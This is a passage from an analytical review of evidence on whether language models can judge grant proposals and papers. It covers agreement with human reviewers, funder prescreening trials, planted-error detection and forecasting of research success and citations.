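The researchers could compare two expert panels on 26 applications, and the panels agreed at 0.62 (margin of error 0.32 to 0.81). Correcting Gemma's 0.33 for this agreement gives about 0.42, close to the UK figure, although 26 applications are too few for the match to mean much. The age of the files is another problem, because the training data of a model built decades later may include which ideas from 1994 succeeded, or even who won the fellowships. Sandström and Thelwall think it unlikely that the models had learned who won, because such models rarely learn basic facts about individual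 papers. They repeatedly told the models to judge the proposals as of 1994, but an instruction can't remove what a model learned from later text.

### Time on a neutron instrument

Agreement was much higher at a physics facility. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, tested a model on 20 rounds of applications to use three instruments at the Spallation Neutron Source, a Tennessee laboratory where scientists study materials with neutron beams. Applicants submit two-page proposals asking for instrument time rather than money.

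Ding and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash two proposals at a time and had it summarise them, compare them and pick a winner, instead of asking it for marks. Human reviewers could not do this for every pair, because *n* proposals make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 780 for a round of 40. The researchers then turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength *s* and sets the chance that proposal *i* beats proposal *j* at *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). A proposal with a strength of 3 would have a 75% chance of beating one with a strength of 1.

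The rank correlation with reviewers was typically around 0.6 but ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 between rounds. Small samples could account for most of this range, since one instrument usually received 30 to 50 proposals per round. If the true correlation were 0.6 in every round, the measured correlation in rounds of 40 proposals would mostly fall between about 0.35 and 0.77 by chance. The reviewers add more noise, because each proposal had at most three reviewers and each reviewer saw at most nine proposals. Ding and colleagues also report that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 when they remove the 10% of proposals on which model and reviewers differed most, but removing the largest disagreements from any comparison almost inevitably raises the agreement.

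The researchers' treatment of ties probably also inflates the result. They used the model's ranking to break ties in the reviewers' scores, and the reviewers' scores to break ties in the model's ranking. If reviewers had given every proposal the same score, this procedure would have produced perfect agreement.

The higher correlations may come from other differences between the studies, rather than from comparing pairs instead of averaging marks. The neutron proposals were short, complete and confined to one kind of experiment. Staff had already checked that they were feasible, and the instructions told the model to focus on scientific merit. The UK applications covered whole disciplines, and the model received only parts of them. The two studies also used different models. A fair test would apply both methods to the same proposals with the same model.

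Of these three teams, only Ding and colleagues checked the rankings against later results. They counted the publications from accepted proposals and scored each ranking by how high it placed the proposals that produced them, from 0 if all publications came from the bottom-ranked proposal to 1 if all came from the top-ranked one. The model's ranking averaged 0.48 on one instrument, compared with 0.47 for the reviewers', and 0.54 on another, compared with 0.51. The researchers conclude that the model was no worse than reviewers at finding proposals likely to lead to publications.

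A random ranking would average 0.5 on this scale, and neither the model nor the reviewers did clearly better. Including only accepted proposals makes any ranking look weaker, as it does with NIH grants, so the rankings may still be useful. But the result shows that a model's ranking can have a correlation of 0.6 with reviewers' rankings and still show almost no ability to predict publications.

Ding and colleagues estimate that having a model compare every pair in a round of 30 proposals costs about $2, while giving each proposal one hour-long human review costs about $1,650. A screener could therefore afford to repeat the comparisons with several models or several definitions of value.

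### Larger models and UKRI's trial

Confidentiality has influenced which models these studies used. UKRI allowed Thelwall and colleagues to use only models that run offline. They tested small and medium-sized ones because the largest open models need expensive equipment. Sandström and Thelwall made the same choice even though their files were public, because they expected funders to want to keep applications on their own computers. Ding and colleagues sent proposals to a commercial model through providers that agreed not to keep the data.

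None of the three studies used one of the leading models of 2026, so a rho of 0.26 may not be the limit of what models can do. A model that predicted the reviewers' consensus perfectly would reach a rho of about 0.70 with the average of three UK reviewers. But it is hard to say how much a larger model would gain. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma clearly beat the 1-billion version on UK proposals, yet the largest DeepSeek model in the Swedish test did no better than Gemma. Newer models are also harder to back-test, because their training data may include the results of projects that began in 2023 or soon after.

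As part of its measures to speed up grant assessment from October 2026, UKRI plans a retrospective trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the actual funding decisions. The announcement included no results. Funding decisions are a coarser measure than scores because they also depend on the budget and the balance of topics, and because an application that narrowly missed funding is recorded as a rejection, the same as a hopeless one. To learn about the proposals' value, UKRI would also need to track what the funded projects achieved.

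The project behind the UK study also aims to simulate grant review with a model's scores included and to examine how such scores affect equality and diversity, according to the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*. *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, from KMi, an Open University institute and project partner, gave October 2026 as the target for a blueprint that funders could adopt. Simulations would show how often a model changes which applications win, which a correlation indicates only indirectly.

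### Funders that already use AI to reject proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses AI to find weak applications to its health research programme before they go to reviewers. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes three language models that the foundation trained on the full texts and review scores of earlier applications. An application is flagged for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two experienced evaluators then read it, and it goes forward if either has a reasonable doubt about removing it. The models sort applications into classes and do not write assessments as a chatbot does, so their results are only indirect evidence about prompted models such as Gemma.

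In 2022 the foundation ran this system alongside its normal process, without acting on the results. The models flagged 116 of 546 applications, and the evaluators chose to keep 30 of them. One application that the models had flagged and both evaluators had agreed to discard won funding in the normal process. The programme funds roughly 5% of applications, so 116 chosen at random would have included about six winners. The system was therefore much better than chance at avoiding winners, though the low success rate also meant there were few to discard by mistake.

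The foundation used the system in an actual selection process in 2023, when the models flagged 98 of 493 applications for removal. The evaluators kept 35 of these and confirmed the removal of the other 63. One of the 35 reached the interview stage but did not win funding. Nobody knows how many of the 63 would have succeeded, because they never went to full review.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that the models may flag a proposal because it is unusual. The funded application that the system discarded in 2022 was largely different from those that normally succeed. Retraining could make this problem worse, because the foundation expects later versions to learn from applications that earlier versions removed. If an early version wrongly removed an unusual kind of project, later versions could learn to treat that kind as weak. For estimating value, this bias is more serious than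 a few random errors, since an unusual project may have more counterfactual benefit than one that resembles its rivals.

CRANE, a British cyber security research network funded by EPSRC, went much further with less human checking. It offered about £580,000 for pilot projects, with up to £50,000 for each. In its call document (CRANE, 2026), it warned applicants that AI tools might assist in "initial assessment", but promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. In September 2026 it emerged that an AI tool had rejected half of the applications before anyone read them, according to *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026). After academics protested, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications, including those that had passed (*Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’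 to be reassessed*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

The UK correlations give a rough estimate of how many strong applications a funder would lose by rejecting so many. If a model's scores have a correlation of 0.39 with the reviewers' consensus, and both sets of scores are roughly normal, a funder that used the model to remove the bottom half of its applications would lose about 23% of those the consensus would put in the top tenth. A single human reviewer making the same cut would lose about 17%, and a lottery 50%. Using the model to remove only the bottom tenth would lose about 2%, and human checks like la Caixa's could rescue some of those.

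## Comparing a model's review of a paper with human reviews

Most comparisons between models and human reviewers use finished papers rather than proposals, mainly because some reviews of papers are public, while funders usually keep both applications and reviews confidential. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of every submission, including those it rejects. Several journals in the *Nature* family publish the reviews of accepted papers if the authors agree. The public reviews are unrepresentative because they come largely from computer science and neighbouring fields, as *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* notes.

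A model could review papers well and still be poor at judging proposals. Someone reviewing a proposal has to predict whether the experiment will work, whereas a paper already has results, so its reviewer can check whether the data support the conclusions. Once a paper exists, the main uncertainties are how much the result matters and whether others would have found it anyway.

Reviewing a paper takes several abilities, and a model may have some without the others. A reviewer has to find flaws, such as a control group that is too small, write feedback that helps the authors improve the paper, and judge how much the conclusions would matter if they were true. A screener can use the ability to find flaws when estimating a project's chance of success, and the ability to judge importance when estimating the value of success. Helpful feedback may contribute to neither estimate. For example, excellent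 advice on describing the method more clearly may not show whether the work is worth doing.

### How far the criticisms overlap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, carried out the first large comparison. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature*-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, all newer than the model's training data. GPT-4 could process only the first 6,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of each paper, which covered a typical ICLR paper but only about half of a typical *Nature*-family one. It could not process the figures.

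The researchers had GPT-4 list the separate criticisms in each review, whether human-written or model-written. GPT-4 then paired criticisms from different reviews that made the same point and rated each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. The researchers kept only pairs rated 7 or higher, because people did not always accept the looser matches. They checked both steps by hand, and GPT-4 had an F1 score of 96.8% for listing criticisms and 82.4% for matching them. The F1 score combines the share of GPT-4's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. People rejected about 22% of GPT-4's matches, so the overlap figures below are approximate.

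On average, an individual human reviewer had also made 30.9% of GPT-4's criticisms of *Nature*-family papers and 39.2% of its criticisms of ICLR papers. The overlap between two human reviewers was similar, at 28.6% and 35.3%. When the researchers compared GPT-4's review of one *Nature*-family paper with a human review of a different paper from the same journal and broad field, the overlap fell to 0.4%, so generic comments do not explain the result.

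GPT-4 was more likely to make a criticism if several human reviewers had made it. For *Nature*-family papers, it made 11% of the criticisms that only one reviewer had raised and 32% of those that three or more had raised. Overlap was also higher for weak papers. An individual reviewer shared 47% of GPT-4's criticisms of rejected ICLR papers, but only 31% for the best accepted papers, which ICLR chose for talks. Overlap between human reviewers followed the same pattern, at 44% for rejected papers and 24% for the best ones. The evidence on grant review is similar, with experts agreeing much more about poor applications than about excellent ones.

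Overlap with human reviews only indirectly measures how well GPT-4 finds flaws. If no human reviewer made a criticism, GPT-4 may have invented the problem or found one that the reviewers missed. Two human reviewers share fewer than four in ten of their criticisms, so matching their overlap is a low standard.

The topics GPT-4 commented on are more relevant to estimating value. The researchers sorted criticisms of 500 ICLR papers into 11 categories. GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as human reviewers did, but on its novelty only about a tenth as often. Implications bear on the value of success, and novelty bears on counterfactual benefit, so the imbalance suggests that a model could write at length about a project's benefits while neglecting whether they would occur without it.

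However, these counts show only how often GPT-4 raised a subject, not how well it judged it. The examples that Liang and colleagues give suggest that the human and GPT-4 comments also differ in kind. In one human comment on novelty, the reviewer judges the importance of the work, doubting that a new combination of existing techniques is significant enough to publish. In the GPT-4 example, which is about another paper, the model gives advice on writing, suggesting that the authors explain the novelty of their method more explicitly.

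The researchers also surveyed 308 people in artificial intelligence and computational biology who had received GPT-4 reviews of their own papers. Of these, 57.4% found the review helpful or very helpful. The study reports that 82.4% found it more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers. This figure combines about 42% who called it less helpful than many human reviews but more helpful than some, 20% who called it about as helpful, and 20% who called it more helpful. Some participants complained that the reviews lacked in-depth criticism of their methods. All the participants had volunteered, so they may have been more favourable to AI than other researchers.

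### Finding planted errors

A more direct way to test whether reviewers can find flaws is to plant errors in a paper and count how many they catch. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers read three clinical-trial papers without knowing that errors in method had been added, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. They found 27% of the errors. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California has given the test to 15 language models, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report on the team's preprint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and the weakest model found more than half.

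The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found one bad enough to justify rejection. A detection rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flags everything would find every planted error. But the gap is so wide that current models are probably better than a typical reviewer at spotting known kinds of mistake in a trial's methods. The models probably hadn't just memorised the 2008 papers, because they did as well or better in a further test on 58 trials published in 2026, with detection rates of up to 99%.

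This ability could carry over to proposals better than most, because a proposal describes how researchers will assign patients and measure results. It does not extend to judging importance, since a trial of a useless drug can have a perfect method. *PaperCritic*, a model trained to find problems with a paper's soundness, comes with a warning that its reviews should not be the sole basis for acceptance decisions (*PaperCritic* (2026)).

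### Which review editors prefer

King and Worthington (2026) make a stronger claim for AI reviews in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They work at the Harvard institute that set up rapidPeer, a service that pays experts to review papers before the authors submit them to a journal. They had Claude Opus write a review to compare with each of 134 rapidPeer reviews, which covered 124 papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 preferred the Claude review in every pair, Inside Higher Ed reports, and three former editors of leading journals preferred it in 87% of their judgements.

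The editors judged only ten pairs. If each editor judged all ten, 87% is 26 of 30 judgements, with a margin of error from about 70% to 95%. The true margin is wider because the 30 judgements concern the same ten pairs. The preference for Claude's reviews is unlikely to be luck, but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.5 judged far more pairs, but language models tend to favour machine-written text, so its unanimous verdict adds less evidence than that many pairs normally would.

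Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who did not know which reviews were machine-written rated the models' reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

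In *The Machine Starts*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave objects to how the Harvard team judged the reviews. He points out that the judges did not see the papers, so they could tell whether a criticism was clear and well argued but had little means of checking whether it was true. The judges also marked the reviews against a fixed set of criteria. Musgrave argues that the best human reviewers find the few points that matter most and help the editor reach a decision, rather than listing every defect.

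Even if the objections fail, the experiment measures the quality of reviews, not whether reviewers correctly identified the papers that mattered. The editors rated how well each review dealt with seven areas: sources, weaknesses, methods, theory and ideas, framing, communication, and figures and tables. Similarly, Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the study as a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help to improve papers, but thinks that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers.

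King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could make science more uniform, because models tend towards conventional and majority views. This tendency would do more harm to a value estimate for an unusual project than to a review's advice on statistics or presentation, where the harm could be small.

### Telling the best papers from the good ones

Scores come closer to a judgement of importance than written comments do. ICLR asks reviewers to rate a paper's overall value to its research community, although this rating also takes into account whether the work is sound. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested whether three recent models would give ratings similar to the human reviewers'. They chose 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which 100 were rejected, 100 were accepted as posters and 100 were accepted as talks ("oral"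 papers, a much smaller and more select group at the conference). They matched the groups by topic so that a model could not do well just by favouring fashionable subjects.

Each model reviewed every paper once, with web search turned off and any mention of the decision removed. It had to choose a rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The table gives the median ratings.

| Decision | Human reviewers' average | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
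|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Human reviewers rated oral papers significantly higher than posters, but none of the models did. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave oral papers lower ratings than people did. Gemini gave higher ratings than people did in every group, including an 8 for 16 rejected papers. Human reviewers used both 0 and 10, but no model used either. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) reports that a larger analysis of 11,000 machine-written reviews also found their ratings less variable and more positive than people's.

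The test statistics in the ICLR study allow a rough estimate of pairwise accuracy. They closely fit a sample of 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, not the full 200 and 100, so the tests may have covered only half the sample. On that assumption, and with ties counted as half, GPT-5.4 rated the accepted paper higher in 79% of pairs of accepted and rejected papers, Claude in 75% and Gemini in 69%, compared with 92% for the human reviewers' average. The comparison unfairly favors the human reviewers because ICLR used those same reviews to make its decisions.

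The models' failure to pick out the oral papers may be partly due to their coarse ratings. A single rating in steps of two can barely separate a good paper from an excellent one, whereas the average of several human ratings can fall between those steps. Averaging repeated runs, as Thelwall and colleagues did with grant applications, might reveal differences that don't show in a single run. ICLR's choice of oral papers is also an imperfect measure of importance, as Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledge. But a model that gives good and excellent work the same rating cannot help a screener decide whether a benefit is large enough to justify a risk.

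The study also found that the models' reviews more often criticized papers for comparing their method with too few existing ones, while people's reviews more often raised the cost of computing. Both frequently mentioned limited novelty, so GPT-4's neglect of novelty in 2023 may have been due to that model or its instructions rather than to language models in general.

Models may have written some of the "human" reviews. Pangram Labs estimated that 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, though *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this estimate has not been peer reviewed. If the estimate is right, the comparison is partly between models, which probably makes them look more like people than they are. *AppliedScientist* (2026) avoided this problem by using ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2021. But old reviews, like the 1994 Swedish files, may concern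 work whose outcome is in a recent model's training data.

### Training a model to predict the score

Researchers can train a smaller program on past ratings instead of asking a chatbot for a rating. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents their content, then trained a simple neural network to predict the paper's average review score from those numbers.

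They tested the network on 200 submissions to ICLR 2024. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the average human score, compared with 0.16 for an automated reviewer from The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out and write up research. The automated reviewer dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what prompting a current model would achieve. A single human reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.41 with the average of the paper's other reviews. That figure probably slightly understates the human reviewers' advantage over the network, because leaving out one review makes the average noisier. Across all the ICLR papers in the researchers' collection, the human correlation was 0.50.

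The network did well given that its input didn't include the body of the paper, but it seems to have learned what reviewers at one conference prefer. When the researchers trained it on ICLR papers alone, it picked the higher-scoring paper in 59% of pairs. When they trained and tested it on papers from many conferences and workshops together, its accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. They suggest that standards differ between venues and that the wider range of topics makes papers harder to compare. A funder that trained a similar network on its own past scores could face the same problem if it used the network on a different scheme.

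Hoepner and colleagues also measured how much a paper's results help the network's predictions. They used a language model to extract each paper's research hypothesis and trained the network on that alone. Accuracy on ICLR papers fell from 59% to 57%. The network trained on abstracts had relied on phrases that report success, such as "a speedup compared to state-of-the-art systems", which no proposal can contain. The one trained on hypotheses relied more on the names of methods and topics.

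The small drop is only weak evidence that little is lost in moving from papers to proposals. All the hypotheses came from finished papers, so the test left out ideas that had failed before anyone wrote them up, and 57% is not far above guessing to begin with. For NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, the researchers could also test predictions of reviewers' separate impact scores, which were less accurate than predictions of overall scores (54% compared with 58%).

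QED Science's commercial system for the life sciences avoids the single-conference problem by comparing papers across a whole field. The company used it to score 57,455 preprints (papers posted before peer review) for validity and originality, without showing it who had written them. Among the preprints that journals later published, higher scores tended to go with higher-ranking journals, according to The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality*. The evidence comes from the company's own white paper. A journal's rank also largely reflects the judgments of editors and reviewers, so the result still measures agreement with experts.

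### Agreement about impact in medical research

*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) separates agreement about a project's impact from agreement about its other qualities. The study used 160 medical research abstracts from a meeting at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio. Fourteen senior researchers divided up the abstracts, with two people rating each one from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Three models rated all the abstracts with the same instructions.

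The researchers sent the abstracts in batches of ten so that the models could compare them. In a pilot test, batching had lowered the models' scores and brought them closer to the human reviewers' scores. The table shows agreement between each model and the human reviewers on six of the criteria, and agreement among the three models. The measure is the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement.

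| Criterion | ChatGPT-5 and people | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and people | Gemini 3 Pro and people | The three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Clarity | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Research question | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Likely audience engagement | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Wider applicability | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

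The models agreed with people moderately well about how clearly an abstract described its results, but much less about its impact or wider applicability. Gemini's agreement with people on impact was indistinguishable from zero. As in the Swedish fellowship study, the models agreed more with one another than with people, although the two sets of figures come from different formulas, so they are not strictly comparable.

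The low agreement may not be entirely due to the models. If the human reviewers disagreed with one another about impact, no model could have matched them closely. All three models also gave most abstracts high marks for impact, with averages between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5. Liu and colleagues reject the idea that a narrow range of scores explains Gemini's result, because its scores varied about as much as the other two models' did.

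Even perfect agreement on this criterion would not have shown that a model could judge importance. Under the instructions, an abstract gets the top mark of 5 if it "clearly explains importance and potential impact of the work" and the bottom mark of 1 if it does not discuss significance. An abstract that argues clearly for a minor finding could therefore score higher than one that reports an important finding without explaining why it matters. Grant applicants nearly always explain why their work matters, so a model that scored proposals on this explanation would give almost all of them high marks.

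## Predicting whether research will succeed and be cited

Impact scores can depend on how persuasively an abstract presents the work's importance. Researchers can avoid this weakness by testing a model's predictions against later events, which don't depend on the abstract's persuasiveness. They can compare the model's estimate of the chance of success with the experiment's result, and its estimate of the value of success with how often other scientists cited the work.

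### Which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model can predict which ideas will succeed in AI research, where results are usually scores on standard tests called benchmarks. They gave the model two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which would do better on more of the benchmarks in a set of at least three.

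A language model extracted the ideas and results from conference papers, with instructions to keep the results out of the descriptions of the ideas. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, so differences between laboratories' methods could not determine the winner. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the original papers. They found wrong labels in 11% of the pairs they sampled in the first round of cross-checking and 2.5% in the fourth. The final data had 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

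Wen and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the training pairs and gave it summaries of related papers found by a search program. This system picked the better idea in 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and the reasoning model o3 did about as well. The researchers describe both results as no better than guessing.

That description may be slightly unfair to the untuned models. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as right only if the model chose the better idea both times. Guessing at random each time would score only 25%. A model with no skill could reach 50% only if it always chose the same idea in both orders. If o3 often changed its answer when the order changed, a score near 50% shows some skill.

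To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right for 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best specialist on each topic would have raised the human score to 60.0%, but the researchers identified the best specialists by their answers to these same pairs, which inflates that score.

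A gap of seven pairs could be due to chance, but the finding that the specialists did badly is more solid. They had little shared sense of which ideas would work. Their individual votes matched their group's majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues describe as similar to the agreement between conference reviewers. Five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to form it.

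The system might have used a shortcut, such as always preferring the more complicated idea. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right in 81% of pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% where it did not. The system may have relied on such features a little, but it was often right without their help.

Published pairs also differ from the proposals that a funder receives, because conferences mostly accept papers about ideas that worked. The researchers therefore ran a small test on ideas that had never appeared online. Half came from a language model and half from specialists, and other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat an existing method and was right for 21 of 33 (63.6%). This is closer to what a screener needs to know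 than which of two ideas is better, since the better idea may still not work. But with only 33 ideas, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 78%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 64%, both for ideas that work and for ideas that fail. If 20 of 100 proposals would succeed, the model would predict success for about 13 of those 20 and about 29 of the other 80. A proposal would then have a 31% chance of success if the model predicted success, and a 12% chance if it predicted failure. If success would save 1,000 years of healthy life, the prediction would change the expected benefit from 200 years to about 310 or 120. This would change the screener's decision only if the expected harm from misuse lay between 200 years and the new figure.

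### Small models and unfamiliar fields

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested whether much smaller models could learn the same skill. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public rankings of language-processing methods. They labelled each pair by which idea did better on a single benchmark, so the label did not depend on combining several results.

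Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on the test pairs from 20.1% to 77.1%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning. The researchers used the same two-order rule as Wen and colleagues, so the untuned Qwen3 did slightly worse than random guessing. The tuned model was more accurate when the two ideas' results were further apart, scoring 71% at a gap of about one standard deviation and 86% at about two.

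The two teams' 77% scores are not equivalent. Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in every test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Mule and colleagues' main test ideas came from the same years as their training ideas, so Qwen3 may have been trained on text about many of the test ideas.

They also built a harder test of 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, using papers from 2024 onwards. The model that had scored 77.1% fell to 45.7%. The best of the other versions they trained reached 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These scores are still well above 25%, but the drop suggests that much of the skill does not carry over. Because both the field and the dates changed, the test can't show which change caused the drop.

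The best small model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' data. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 scored 77% after fine-tuning, which is the fairer comparison, although the small model had the disadvantage of training on a different set of pairs.

The researchers hoped their models would also explain their predictions, but the version that did best on both outside tests often gave superficial reasons, such as one idea being "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. A screener could not rely on such an explanation to justify a decision to an applicant.

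### Predicting results in the natural sciences

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covers experiments that have more in common with research on pathogens. It contains 405 questions about real experiments, half of them in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. The researchers took the experiments from papers published after 31 March 2025, a date they chose because it was after the models' training data ended, and they turned off web search.

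For each question, specialists described the experiment's set-up and measurements and asked what the result would be. About 40% of the questions offered three or four options, 32% asked for an answer in words, and 28% asked for a number, which had to fall within a range the specialists considered close enough.

Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, answering questions in their own subfields, got about 20% right. If each multiple-choice question had one right answer, random guessing would have scored 10% to 13% overall, so the weakest models did little better than chance. The experts scored 9% in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

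Many of these questions asked for a detailed finding or an exact quantity, whereas someone estimating a project's chance of success wants to know whether the experiment will work. The scores therefore don't mean that a model would misjudge four projects out of five. Newer models may do better than those the study used, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

More worryingly, the models were poor at judging which results they could predict. Models and experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each experiment's result without running it. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no more informative.

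The experts' skill was limited in scope, since their overall score of 20% implies that they gave the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions. The question formats may also explain part of the pattern, because an exact number is obviously harder to predict than a choice among four options. However, the models did not use this clue, although it was available to them too.

For a screener, the models' uninformative confidence ratings matter more than their low scores. If a model gives one vaccine trial a confidence of 5 and another a confidence of 2, the screener learns nothing about which prediction to trust. Sehwag and colleagues found that the models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as predictable. This offers a partial remedy, because an expert could decide when to consult the model. But when experts are surest, their own predictions are already right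 about 80% of the time, so the model may have little to add.

Giving the models background facts that specialists had selected raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes first, their accuracy usually fell. They seem to be poor at identifying which existing knowledge is relevant to a new experiment, which is much of what an expert reviewer contributes.

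### An earlier, more hopeful test

An earlier study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models and human experts could tell real abstracts from copies with altered results. The test, BrainBench, used abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. The researchers altered each copy by, for example, changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. Models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Models were also right more often when they were more confident.

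The researchers didn't ask the models for an answer in words. They measured each abstract's perplexity, which is how surprising a model finds a text. If the model gives the *i*-th of *t* words (or parts of words) a probability *p*ᵢ, based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gave every word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Luo and colleagues treated the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and the difference in perplexity as its confidence. The model was right more often when the difference was larger.

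BrainBench is an easier test than SciPredict because it always gives the true result as one of two options. The test-taker only has to recognise it and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A scientist planning an experiment must also think of the possible results. Sehwag and colleagues showed that this matters by removing the options from their multiple-choice questions, which lowered nearly all the models' scores even though the experiments were the same.

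Researchers write an abstract's opening sentences after they know the result, so those sentences may hint at it. Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when given only the sentences with the results. They take this as evidence that the models combined the background and methods with the findings. It could also mean that the models used hints in the framing, which a proposal would not contain. Wen and colleagues consider the BrainBench task easy, noting that even a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scores above 80%.

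The two findings about confidence are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Luo and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence in words. The probabilities may therefore contain useful information about a model's reliability that its stated ratings don't convey. Companies that sell access to models often hide these probabilities, so a screener would have to correct the stated ratings using past results or use an open model.

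On BrainBench, models and people mostly found different questions hard (the correlation was only 0.15), so a person and a model could catch some of each other's mistakes. Several models would catch fewer of each other's mistakes, because the correlation between models was 0.75.

### Learning which papers will be cited

An experiment can succeed and still matter little. To estimate how much a success would matter, Tong and colleagues trained models to predict which of two papers would earn more citations. They made 720,341 training pairs from 2.1 million papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. They matched the papers in each pair by subject and date, and required their citation counts to differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count.

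For each pair, a model read the titles, abstracts and publication dates, wrote out its reasoning and made a choice. It did this several times, and the training program gave each attempt 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The program then compared each attempt with the others for the same pair:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes reasoning like that in the correct attempts more likely and reasoning like that in the wrong ones less likely, so nobody has to tell the model what makes a paper influential. In one case, the trained model correctly chose a paper about an optimisation algorithm over one about producing training data, reasoning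 that such algorithms stay useful for longer.

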